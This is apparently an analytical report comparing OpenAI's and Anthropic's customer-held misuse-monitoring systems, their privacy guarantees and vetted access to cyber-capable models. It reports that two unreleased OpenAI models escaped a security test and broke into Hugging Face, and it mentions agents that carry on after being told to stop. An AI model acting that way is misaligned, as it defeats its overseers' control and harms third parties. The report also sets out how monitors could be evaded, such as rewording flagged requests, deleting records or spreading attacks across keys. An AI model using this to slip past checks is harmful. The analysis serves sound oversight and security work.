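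Anthropic chose these testimonials, and the firms had reasons to praise a product they had helped to shape. None of the firms says it had stopped using Fable. But Anthropic built a free system and suspended its rule for eligible customers in the meantime, which is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than any complaint. Individual subscribers, who have far less bargaining power, got no such change.

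### Whether the objection is to the store or to its holder

Keeping the records in a cloud account the customer already uses removes the vendor problem. It also removes most of the concern about privilege and inside information, provided that the firm's own cleared staff do any review and no outsider reads the text. A bank would also no longer be exposed to a lawsuit against its AI provider in which it had no part.

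The risk of theft depends partly on who holds the records. A customer already has its own codebase, so storing a copy itself adds less risk than sending one elsewhere, and a thief would have to attack firms one by one. But the log still brings together material that was previously kept apart. A bank, for example, separates its merger advisers from its traders, and a single store of everyone's prompts would undermine that separation unless the bank restricted access to it as carefully as to the original files.

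Court orders for records go to whoever holds them. If a customer keeps a 30-day log and is sued, it may have to preserve the log and disclose it as evidence, but it can at least argue its own case and assert its own privilege. Under ZDR without any log, neither side would have the record, which may be the main reason a company that expects litigation would choose it.

The GDPR's rules on data minimisation and storage apply whoever holds the records. A customer that stores its employees' prompts for 30 days has to justify this to them, and it gains a detailed record of their work that managers might use to judge performance. Employees who object to being recorded at all gain nothing when their employer holds the records instead of the provider, and may prefer the more distant provider.

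## Monitoring records that the customer keeps

If a firm stores its own prompts, someone still has to search them for attacks. Large companies already watch for employees who misuse their systems, but Anthropic found that these companies wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer holds the records and the provider supplies the software that searches them. Both providers say that their employees cannot read the text that the software searches, but customers have limited means of checking this.

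### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI built PSP on top of the classifiers that already check each request from a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). It offers two versions, which differ mainly in where they store the text. In the first, "ZDR with PSP", the customer provides the storage. OpenAI described the process in its August preview, and its developer guide has since added the set-up requirements.

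1. The customer sets up storage that it controls and meets further technical and operational requirements, which OpenAI lists in a separate guide.
2. When a request arrives, the real-time classifiers check it and the model answers, as under ordinary ZDR.
3. The prompt and output go into the customer's encrypted storage.
4. An automated reviewer reads related interactions together. Besides attacks spread over several requests, OpenAI wants it to catch agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.
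5. If the reviewer finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal that gives only the alert's category and severity.
6. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with the information in its own systems and may send OpenAI some of it to support an appeal.

OpenAI's main guide to data controls doesn't specify how long the records must stay in the customer's storage, and it doesn't mention an index of them on OpenAI's side. The reviewer needs some way to find an account's earlier requests, however. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who argues that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. A list of account numbers and times might be enough, and either OpenAI or the customer could hold it.

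In the second version, "Private Retention with PSP" (formerly "Eyes Off"), the encrypted text stays on OpenAI's infrastructure. A customer may get this version without choosing it, because OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for a given model. OpenAI may then keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. It does not give the size of the sample, which affects how well it can detect attacks spread across requests. If it kept one unflagged request in ten at random, it would hold both parts of a two-part attack in only one case in a hundred.

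It is also unclear who can decrypt these logs. In the August preview, OpenAI promised an option to store the text under keys that the customer controls, with no copy for OpenAI's staff. The developer guide describes the Private Retention logs as encrypted but does not name the key holder. OpenAI lets customers use their own keys, held with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, for application state such as saved conversations, but the guide does not extend this to monitoring logs. A company that OpenAI moves to Private Retention should ask who holds the key before sending anything sensitive.

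Private Retention covers three of OpenAI's API services and leaves out image generation, speech and stored files. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's health-data agreement can use Private Retention for patient records.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS keeps the 30-day requirement of Anthropic's June rule but lets the customer store the text. When a request reaches a workspace set up for EFS, the provider writes an encrypted record to the customer's cloud account. Exame, drawing on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the record can include the model's reasoning (the working it writes out before it answers) as well as the prompt and output. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that the provider holds a temporary copy during the transfer and promptly deletes it afterward.

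Automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records. When Anthropic announced EFS in September, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted that the company had not given the length of the window. By the time the beta launched, it was 30 days. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software would run occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The scans look for cyberattacks, stolen keys and attempts to develop biological weapons.

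Who runs the detector depends on where the customer buys Claude. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs it and the data never leaves that company's environment. Anthropic apparently runs it for customers who buy from Anthropic directly. Wells Fargo said in a testimonial for Anthropic, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

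When the detector finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert record that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. In engineering, that term usually means an argument that a system is safe to use. The record gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers, but not the text, of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team collects it from the firm's storage or through an API, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, the team has seven calendar days to respond, according to Abdullahi. Anthropic also receives an alert and some metadata but cannot open the conversations.

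Abdullahi says the customer's team reads the flagged transcripts, but Exame reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both can be true if the team uses the identifiers to look up the conversations in the company's own application logs, or if Anthropic provides a controlled way to open flagged records. In the first case, a company that keeps no such logs would receive alerts about conversations it could not read. Anthropic may have chosen the protected format to stop customers from collecting Claude's reasoning, which would be useful for training a competing model.

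Anthropic designed customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a bank that wants to exclude Anthropic's reviewers has to turn on fully automated review as well as customer-owned storage.

The protection covers requests made through the Messages API, Anthropic's main interface for sending prompts. It excludes files uploaded through the file service, the results of bulk requests, code-execution containers and session data from Claude Managed Agents, a service that Anthropic hosts. It also excludes workspaces in HIPAA mode. Hospitals that moved to Anthropic's HIPAA-ready service to use Fable therefore seem to get no benefit from EFS, although they have some of the strongest reasons to want it.

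The beta supports Anthropic's own platform, its version on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Bedrock customers may face a deadline. In a notice written before the beta, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 only until 31 December 2026. The default retention would then apply to them again, so a customer that wanted to avoid it would have to move to EFS by that date.

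### One suspicious session in both systems

Suppose a thief steals an API key from a developer at a bank. On Monday the thief asks how an attacker could exploit a weakness in a file-sharing program. On Thursday, in a new session, the thief asks how to keep remote access to a server and which security tools would notice. The real-time classifiers pass both sessions because administrators often ask such questions. The sequence of requests resembles an example that OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave reporters, which The Next Web also recounts in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

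If the bank uses ZDR with PSP, both sessions go into the bank's storage. After Thursday's session, the automated reviewer reads them together and raises an alert. OpenAI learns that the bank's account has triggered, say, a high-severity cyber alert, but not what the thief asked or which program was involved. It can suspend the key at once. The bank gets the full alert, checks its own systems, finds that the developer was on holiday that week and cancels the key.

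If the bank uses EFS, the two sessions again go into its storage, and the next scan produces a Safety Case that lists both transcripts. Anthropic receives its own alert. The bank's security team identifies the key's owner, cancels the key and reports the theft. The seven-day deadline is long for a live intrusion, since some of the breaches in Anthropic's September threat report took two or three hours. The bank would therefore do well to treat a new Safety Case as urgent.

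If the user was instead a tester whom the bank had hired to attack its own network, the prompts could contain the same evidence. Under EFS, the bank tells Anthropic that the work was authorised. Under PSP, OpenAI may already have suspended the key, in which case the bank has to appeal and decide how much of the test to disclose. OpenAI cannot distinguish a hired tester from a thief by category and severity alone, so it must either act on alerts that may well be false or wait for the customer to explain. Its preview leaves this choice open.

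### The two systems compared

Gogia said that in the August dispute, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic adopted OpenAI's arrangement for eligible customers on 1 September, which narrowed the differences between the two companies.

| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic: EFS |
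|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the text | Customer's storage | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer's cloud storage |
| Keys | Customer | Unstated in OpenAI's developer guide | Customer |
| Who runs the detector | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and the Google-managed service |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity of an alert | Category and severity of an alert | An alert and metadata, without the text |
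| Who reviews flagged cases | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, from the firm's own records; OpenAI's only if the law requires it | Customer's staff, who report back |
| Who can suspend access | OpenAI, on the basis of the signal | OpenAI, on the basis of the signal | Customer decides how to respond; Anthropic's announcement does not cover suspension |
| Cost | No price in OpenAI's preview or guide | No price in OpenAI's preview or guide | No charge from Anthropic; customer pays its cloud company |

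A customer can cancel its own keys under any of these arrangements. Anthropic's usage policies still apply under EFS, so Anthropic presumably keeps some power to cut off a customer that ignores its alerts. But Anthropic cannot read the transcripts, so it would have to act on the same kind of limited evidence as OpenAI, or on the customer's failure to reply.

Storage costs little. Turow told Metz that he expected the cost to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage, and a rough calculation supports this. Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 gigabytes. At a typical price of two or three cents per gigabyte a month, a company would pay about a dollar a month to store them, plus charges for reading, writing and moving the data. An agent that resends a long conversation with every step could multiply the volume many times, but storage would still be inexpensive.

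Staff time costs far more. Help Net Security points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If three in four cases are false and each takes an hour to check, a firm spends four hours of skilled work on each real incident. A large bank has a team that does this every day, but a small software company may have nobody who can tell a genuine intrusion from a developer's experiment. Gogia argues that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer, and that PSP doesn't replace a company's own forensic records.

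### How software can read text that staff cannot

The detector has to decrypt the records before it can compare them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* observed in September that neither company had explained how its software could read data that the company claimed not to see. Engineers can do this in several ways, which differ in how much the customer has to take on trust.

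The simplest method is restricted service access. Cloud systems assign identities to programs as well as to people, so the owner of a storage account can allow one program to read it and refuse everyone else. Customer-managed keys add a second control. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that a customer creates a key in its own account with Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's key service and lets Anthropic use it to encrypt certain data that Claude stores. The customer can replace the key, audit its use and remove Anthropic's access.

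With these controls a bank can see when the detector opened its records and how many it opened, but not what it did with them. If the provider changed the detector to copy every prompt containing the word "merger", the bank's log would show the same permitted program reading the same files. The bank still relies on the provider's internal discipline, as it did under the June rule, although the provider no longer stores a month of text on its own disks. The bank can withdraw the key, but that also stops the monitoring, and the provider would presumably then withdraw the covered model.

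Confidential computing removes some of this dependence. Ordinarily, a computer decrypts data into its memory to work on it, and an administrator who controls the operating system can copy that memory. A processor built for confidential computing encrypts a region of memory, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and blocks the operating system from reading it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how a company can use a TEE to run its model on someone else's machine without exposing the model's files to the host's operating system or an unauthorised administrator. The same arrangement could shield a bank's prompts from the company that runs the detector. Red Hat notes that the protection must also cover graphics chips, because language models run on them.

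The bank would still need to know which program was running in the protected region. Remote attestation provides evidence of this, and a detector could rely on it.

1. The provider gives the customer a fingerprint of the detector, a short number calculated from its code. Changing any part of the code changes the fingerprint.
2. When the detector starts, the processor calculates the fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a secret built into the chip.
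3. The customer's key service checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on the approved list.
4. If both checks succeed, the service releases the key, and the detector decrypts the records inside the protected region. Only the alert leaves.

If an administrator added code to copy out prompts, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* applies attestation to AI features in a messaging service. Meta treats control over the code as a way to limit how data is used, since data that only an approved program can read can be used only in the ways that program allows.

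Attestation is limited because a fingerprint identifies a program without revealing what it does, so someone the customer trusts has to read the code. This is a particular problem for misuse detection. Providers have good reason not to publish a detector's code, because attackers would study it to learn how to avoid detection. An outside auditor could inspect the code confidentially and publish the fingerprint of the version inspected.

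Frequent updates make this harder. A detector that must recognise novel attacks may change every week, and each change produces a new fingerprint. Requiring the customer to approve each version delays its protection against new attacks, but letting the provider approve its own versions makes the check much weaker.

The alert must also be too small to carry the text. A safety signal with ten possible categories and four levels of severity can take 40 values, or about 5.3 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 40). That is roughly the information in a single letter of the alphabet, so even a malicious detector would need a great many alerts to leak a paragraph. OpenAI's signal seems to be of this kind. The "metadata" that Anthropic receives could be larger, depending on which fields it contains.

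Even when a system is well built, the customer still has to trust other companies. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users of such clouds depend on the hardware manufacturer, network operators and the abuse-monitoring system itself. It adds that the privacy guarantee is weaker than that of end-to-end encryption, in which only the two ends of a conversation can decrypt it.

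### What the companies have documented

OpenAI's developer guide states that storage must be customer-controlled and that Private Retention logs are excluded from human review. It does not present confidential computing or attestation as part of PSP. The guide refers readers to a technical white paper, where prospective customers should check whether they can verify the detector's code or have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that staff have no keys.

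OpenAI is clearly interested in the stronger methods. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, gave a talk on privacy-enhancing safeguards for AI services at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, he argues that safety does not require broad access to users' data, and that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without making human access routine. He calls the subject an open area of exploration and lists unsolved difficulties, including software updates, appeals and incident handling. An appeal may require a person to read the text that the system was built to hide.

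Anthropic has documented the customer's control over storage, keys and access logs. Its statements that no employee can review the text, and that it does not use the text to train models or classifiers, are promises about its own conduct. Its September announcement of EFS mentions neither confidential computing nor attestation. Anthropic knows these techniques, since it published a paper with Pattern Labs on confidential inference, covering isolated memory and cryptographic attestation. That paper is about running the main model on protected hardware, not scanning stored records.

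EFS on Bedrock or the Google-managed service offers a different kind of assurance. A bank that already trusts Amazon with its files also relies on Amazon to run the detector, so the text never reaches the company that wrote the detector. Amazon has its own reasons to keep the text confidential, but the customer still cannot inspect what the software does. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found in early September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design. Gogia considered the designs entirely feasible and thought verifying them was the hard part.

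### What "zero" means here

Under EFS and ZDR with PSP, "zero" applies to the provider's copy of the text, not to the alerts. A provider could keep a record that a named bank had three high-severity cyber alerts in October, which would interest a competitor or journalist even without the prompts.

Under EFS, the provider's software can also read a prompt for 30 days, whereas under the original form of ZDR it could do so only while serving the request. A customer that wants no copy of its text kept is therefore worse off under EFS than under the temporary exemption for Fable, which leaves no log anywhere, but better off than under the June rule.

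OpenAI's Private Retention is not zero retention in either sense, and OpenAI does not call it that. The distinction is easy to miss because both versions are called Private Safety Processing, and because a customer who loses ZDR for one model may still use others under the old terms.

A court may one day have to decide whether someone suing an AI provider can obtain logs held on a customer's servers. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed this question. American civil procedure allows a party to demand documents in an opponent's "possession, custody, or control", and a litigant could argue that a provider whose software reads the logs has some control over them. The provider could reply that the customer can delete the files or revoke the key at any time. This argument would be weaker if the customer's contract required it to keep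 the logs for 30 days.

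## Which attackers each arrangement can catch

To stop an attack, software has to detect it, and whoever is alerted has to be willing and able to act. Moving the records from the provider to the customer means the customer gets the alert instead. A bank will cancel its API key if it learns that a thief is using it, but a company that is itself breaking into other networks will ignore the alert.

Business customers now use one of four arrangements: zero data retention (ZDR) alone, 30-day storage by the provider or its cloud partner, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), or OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing (PSP). EFS and PSP both search text that the customer holds.

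Neither company appears to have published detection rates, so the ratings below are judgements based on who holds the text, who receives the alert and who can cut off access. "Weak" means an attack split into harmless-looking requests would probably get through. Classifiers can stop blatant requests under all four arrangements.

| Attacker | ZDR alone | Provider's 30-day store | EFS | ZDR with PSP |
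|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with one account | Weak | Good | Weak, but outsiders rarely qualify | Fair, but outsiders rarely qualify |
| Outsider with many accounts | Weak | Good within one store, weak across cloud companies | Weak across customers | Weak across customers |
| Thief with a company's key | Weak | Fair | Good | Good |
| Dishonest employee | Weak | Fair | Good, unless the employee handles the alerts | Good, with the same exception |
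| Customer that is itself the attacker | Weak | Good | Weak | Fair |
| Agent exceeding its instructions | Fair | Good | Good, outside the excluded services | Good |

### Outsiders with their own accounts

Providers grant ZDR, EFS and PSP only to organisations they approve, so a stranger who signs up with a credit card can't choose them. The provider therefore stores the stranger's requests and can search them, whatever terms other customers, such as banks, have negotiated. An outsider who obtained an EFS account would receive the alerts about their own attack, because those alerts go to the customer.

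Outsiders may also use a model through another firm's product. Anthropic is working to support EFS in such products where the firm's own customers are eligible. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, wrote in a testimonial for Anthropic that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". If Anthropic doesn't receive identities, a thousand of Cognition's users could look like one account to Anthropic, and only Cognition could tell who asked for what. This arrangement can catch attackers if the reseller watches its users closely. A young company is less likely to do that than Anthropic if it depends on those users for revenue and employs nobody to read alerts.

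### Thieves, employees and agents

Customers are better placed than providers to catch attackers who are using customers' accounts. As Help Net Security points out, a stolen key produces requests that look ordinary one at a time, so ZDR alone is weak against this kind of attack. With 30 days of text, the provider can see that the key's use has changed, but it has to ask the company whether the key was stolen or a tester was hired. EFS and PSP send the alert to people who can ask a colleague.

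The customer loses this advantage if the intruder has taken over its cloud account as well as its key. The intruder might then delete the stored records or switch off the alerts, which they could not do if the provider held the records. A customer can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate cloud account and locking them against early deletion.

Employers also know which staff test security for a living. If a department shares one key, the provider sees a single user, but the employer's logs may show who sent each request. The employer is less able to catch an employee who reads the alerts or administers the storage, and in a small firm one person may do both. Metz reports that under EFS Anthropic also receives an alert, so this employee can't hide that a case exists. They can still dismiss it as an authorised test, unless the firm requires a second person to approve each dismissal.

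A real-time classifier that judges actions can read a whole session without stored text, so it can catch some agents that exceed their instructions. It will miss an agent whose behaviour looks wrong only over several sessions. A customer that holds the records knows what it allowed the agent to do, but the provider has to infer this from the prompts. However, EFS excludes Anthropic's code-execution containers and the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts, so it misses some agent activity. PSP is meant to catch agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop, but a monitor that reads stored text can do this only if the order to stop appears in the text. The order might not appear there if the user gave it by pressing a button in the company's own software.

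A customer whose agent has harmed someone else may also want to keep quiet about it. The Indian Express reports that two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a security test OpenAI was running internally and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers host AI models. If a customer's agent had done the same under PSP, OpenAI would have received only the category and severity of an alert. The customer, which might be liable for the damage, would have decided how much more to disclose.

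### Customers that review their own alerts

The provider's own store is most useful when the customer is the attacker, because it is the only arrangement that lets someone outside the customer's company read the transcripts. Under EFS, the customer's staff investigate each Safety Case (the alert record) and report back to Anthropic. A front company set up by an intelligence service could answer every case with "authorised penetration test", and Anthropic could not read the transcripts to check.

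The alerts would even help such a company avoid detection. Because a Safety Case identifies the flagged transcripts, an attacker could work out which requests had triggered it, reword them and try again until the alerts stopped. A provider with its own store can investigate without telling the attacker. American banks face a similar problem and are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported a suspicious transaction.

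A dishonest customer could also delete incriminating records before the next scan. The provider could detect this by keeping a short fingerprint of every record it sends to the customer's storage, one that changes if the text changes. The detector could then report any missing or altered record. A million 32-byte fingerprints take up only 32 megabytes and contain no readable text. Neither company's announcement describes such a check.

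A provider can act on the safety signal alone, as OpenAI plans to do under PSP. OpenAI does not say what severity leads to suspension or whether a person makes that decision. Under EFS, Anthropic leaves the response to the customer.

An invented example shows the problem with suspending customers on signals alone. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers, one of which is an attacker. In a given month, the attacker has an 80% chance of triggering a high-severity cyber alert, and each honest firm has a 5% chance. Suspending every firm after its first alert would cut off about 50 honest firms in the first month, with an 80% chance of stopping the attacker. If honest firms' alerts were independent from month to month, waiting for alerts in three consecutive months would almost never catch an honest firm, but it would give the attacker three months to work and still miss it about half the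 time. In practice, the alerts are not independent. A company that tests other firms' security may trigger one nearly every month, so a rule based on repeated alerts would mainly suspend defenders.

Providers can also limit these arrangements to vetted firms. According to *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic confirms each organisation's eligibility and does not guarantee access to applicants. Confirming that an applicant is a real bank makes it much less likely that the customer itself is the attacker. But the check happens when the firm applies, so it does not cover what the firm's staff do a year later.

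Vetting also weakens the case for suspending firms on signals alone. If vetting reduced attackers from one firm in 1,000 to one in 100,000, suspension after a first alert would cut off about 5,000 honest firms for each attacker among the customers, instead of 50. A provider that trusts its vetting has good reason to let customers investigate first, as Anthropic does, while one that admits firms more freely needs the power to suspend them. For both, suspending a single key makes sense when an alert suggests the key was stolen, and it is a milder step than closing the account.

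### Linking accounts across separate stores

Software that searches one customer's storage can link activity across all of that customer's keys and employees. It is unclear whether the software can also link accounts of different customers. OpenAI lists bad actors who "coordinate across accounts" among the risks that led it to develop PSP, but does not say whether the system compares text from different companies.

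If a gang spread the 20 suspicious requests from the earlier example over keys stolen from three banks, each bank's detector would receive about seven. The probability of misuse would be about 0.13% at each bank instead of 91%, and no bank would get an alert.

Provider-held records can have the same gap, because AWS and Google Cloud keep and monitor the text of customers who buy through them. Even under the June rule, an attacker with accounts at Anthropic, Amazon and Google leaves three partial records. To link them, competitors would have to share information about their customers. EFS also separates each company's customers from one another.

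The provider could compare alerts instead of text, but a category and a severity are too coarse for this. If 1,000 customers each had 12 false alerts a month, the provider would receive 400 a day. With ten categories and four severity levels, an average of ten customers a day would share each combination by chance.

The detector could make the shared indicator far more specific by including a fingerprint of the internet address that a user was trying to attack. If two banks' detectors sent the same fingerprint for an obscure server, the match would probably not be a coincidence. Security companies have long exchanged similar indicators, such as the fingerprints of malicious files and the addresses of attackers' servers.

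The provider could find out which domain names these fingerprints stood for by calculating the fingerprints of all several hundred million registered names, which would take minutes on an ordinary computer. It would then learn which systems a bank's own testers were examining. Mixing a secret key held by an independent party into the calculation would prevent this. Fingerprints also match only exact copies, so they work for addresses and files but not for a jailbreak that the attacker has reworded. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement mentions shared indicators.

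### Learning from attacks the provider can't read

When an alert contains only a category, the provider can't tell whether the attacker used a known technique that its classifiers should have stopped or a new one. Because Anthropic has promised not to train classifiers on EFS records, its classifiers also can't learn new techniques from the records its engineers can't read.

If an outside tester reports a jailbreak, Anthropic could still update the detector and have it search the records in each customer's storage. The affected customers would get alerts, and Anthropic would learn how many there were. But Anthropic would not discover new techniques by reading those customers' traffic.

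How much this matters depends on where new attacks first appear. An attacker who practises on an ordinary account before using a stolen key leaves a record of the technique in the provider's store, but a more careful one would practise only with the stolen key. The June rule applied to vetted and unvetted businesses alike, so under EFS the provider loses only the evidence that passes through its eligible customers, though these include some of the companies most worth attacking.

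The provider also has trouble correcting its false positives. Suppose customers investigate 400 cyber alerts and report that 300 were legitimate work. Anthropic would know that only a quarter of the alerts were correct, and could raise the threshold or compare two versions of the detector. It would not know that 200 of the mistakes came from the same popular scanning tool. No single customer would notice this either, because each would see only a few of the alerts. A dishonest customer's reports would also make the detector look less accurate than it was.

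OpenAI would learn less under PSP, because its preview mentions no routine report on each alert. Customers may share information voluntarily, but The Indian Express noted in August that there were few other details about how PSP would handle false positives. Customers have a strong reason to appeal if they lose access, but little reason to spend time explaining a mistaken alert that carries no penalty.

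Customers are also likely to withhold their most sensitive text. A bank whose rules prevent Anthropic's reviewers from reading a merger document can't easily send it to them voluntarily. It could remove the client's details and send only the wording that got past the classifier, which is the part an engineer needs. But an employee would have to prepare this, mostly for the benefit of other businesses, and neither company has announced any reward for doing so.

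Reports and appeals don't cover attacks that the detector missed, because without an alert neither the customer nor the provider has any particular reason to look.

### Testing the detection claims

Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst who considers these systems feasible but hard to verify, told CBINEWS that security teams have worked from derived indicators for a generation. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner said such designs might make AI easier to adopt in banking and healthcare. She added that whether they meet privacy rules depends on how they are implemented and on guidance from regulators.

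Customers have to verify both that the provider's staff can't read the text and that the software catches attacks. Outside auditors already test privacy claims. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system for running AI on protected hardware. The auditors found that an attacker who controlled outdated firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) could make it report a false version number. Users' devices would then have trusted a machine from which the attacker could extract secret data. Meta fixed this by checking the version against a certificate signed by the chip's manufacturer. Such an audit could show whether a detector leaked prompts but not how many attacks it missed, so a detector that never raised an alert could pass.

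According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company has disclosed the specific criteria its software uses to classify something as a cyberattack or unsafe. A bank that goes six months without an alert therefore can't tell whether it has had no attacks or the detector has missed them. The bank could test the detector by warning the provider and then staging attacks, with its own testers using a key as a thief would. If ten staged campaigns raised no alert, the detector probably catches fewer than 26% of such campaigns, since a detector that caught 26% would miss ten in a row only about 5% of the time.

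To compare the arrangements, a tester would run the same planted campaigns under each, mixed with the same harmless traffic, and set the detectors to raise equal numbers of false alerts. The tester would record how many campaigns raised an alert, how long the alert took and whether anyone acted on it. The tester would need about 320 campaigns per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like the 11 percentage points that Brown and colleagues measured, at the usual 5% significance level.

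An outside tester might also hesitate to use the provider's store. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI systems with secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the 30-day rule would have exposed the puzzles. A provider that had seen the planted attacks could tune its detector to them, even unintentionally, so the tester would have to write new ones for each round.

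Anthropic could run an easier test on its own records. It could divide the records of accounts already banned for cyber misuse into separate stores, as if they belonged to different customers, and count how many of the accounts its detector still found. To test customers' honesty, an independent reviewer cleared to see the text would have to read a random sample of the cases that customers had dismissed.

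Neither company appears to have published the results of any such test. Bridgewater, an investment firm, evaluated EFS during private testing, as did Salesforce and Stripe, according to Abdullahi. OpenAI tried PSP with early customers. The companies' announcements do not give the share of attacks caught in these trials. Brown and colleagues' simulation comes closest to measuring the effect of linking accounts, but their system could compare text from every account, which a detector confined to one customer's storage can't do.

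## Who gets access to the most capable models

Providers try to prevent attacks by keeping records, limiting what a model will do, and restricting who may use it. Being stricter on one of these can partly make up for being more lenient on another. The more dangerous a provider believes a model is, the stricter the combination has to be.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model's cyber rating determines when the company must have safeguards in place. A model is rated High if it would make large-scale attacks much easier, for example by automating the search for flaws that attackers could use. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release.

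OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first applied the High safeguards in February 2026, as a precaution, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was similarly cautious with GPT-6 Astra in August, when early tests could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls OpenAI had begun to apply during development, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make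 up a trained model). OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Safeguards are needed during development because a model this capable could do harm before any customer uses it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating, but initially reserved the model's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of dual-use work for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external use of tools for unauthorised actions, which it says takes significant computing resources.

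OpenAI decides both whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework, consists of company leaders. OpenAI can also change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August, two weeks before it first used the Critical level.

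### One Anthropic model as two products

Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to approved partners as Mythos, with fewer safeguards. This lets it give trusted customers more capability without training another model. But Fable still has the cyber skills that its classifiers block, so a universal jailbreak would give an anonymous user something close to Mythos. Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak at the end of June, but it thinks making any model completely immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

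Anthropic began choosing partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations for defensive work. Forrester puts the number of partners at roughly 50 in April and 150 in June. Mythos 5 then went to selected Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers.

In October, Anthropic folded Glasswing into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, mentions this change and adds that Google also gave its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted defenders first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all require customers to qualify for access to cyber capabilities.

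### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme now controls access within Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. Since August it has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

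Classifiers outside an OpenAI model and refusals trained into it can both obstruct security work. When OpenAI launched its Blue and Red tiers, it said that Blue removed the external guardrails from its general models. Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research and trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models answered a set of advanced requests under each access arrangement, such as requests to link several exploits together or bypass a login.

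| Arrangement | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to this kind of work. OpenAI recommends Blue for tasks the test did not cover, such as analysing malware, responding to intrusions and checking patches. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures whether a model answers, not the quality of the answer.

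OpenAI's help pages list who may apply. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Since September, they have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. A company applies through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about its security skills and planned work. Red is open only to approved businesses, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions for individuals. Governments apply separately.

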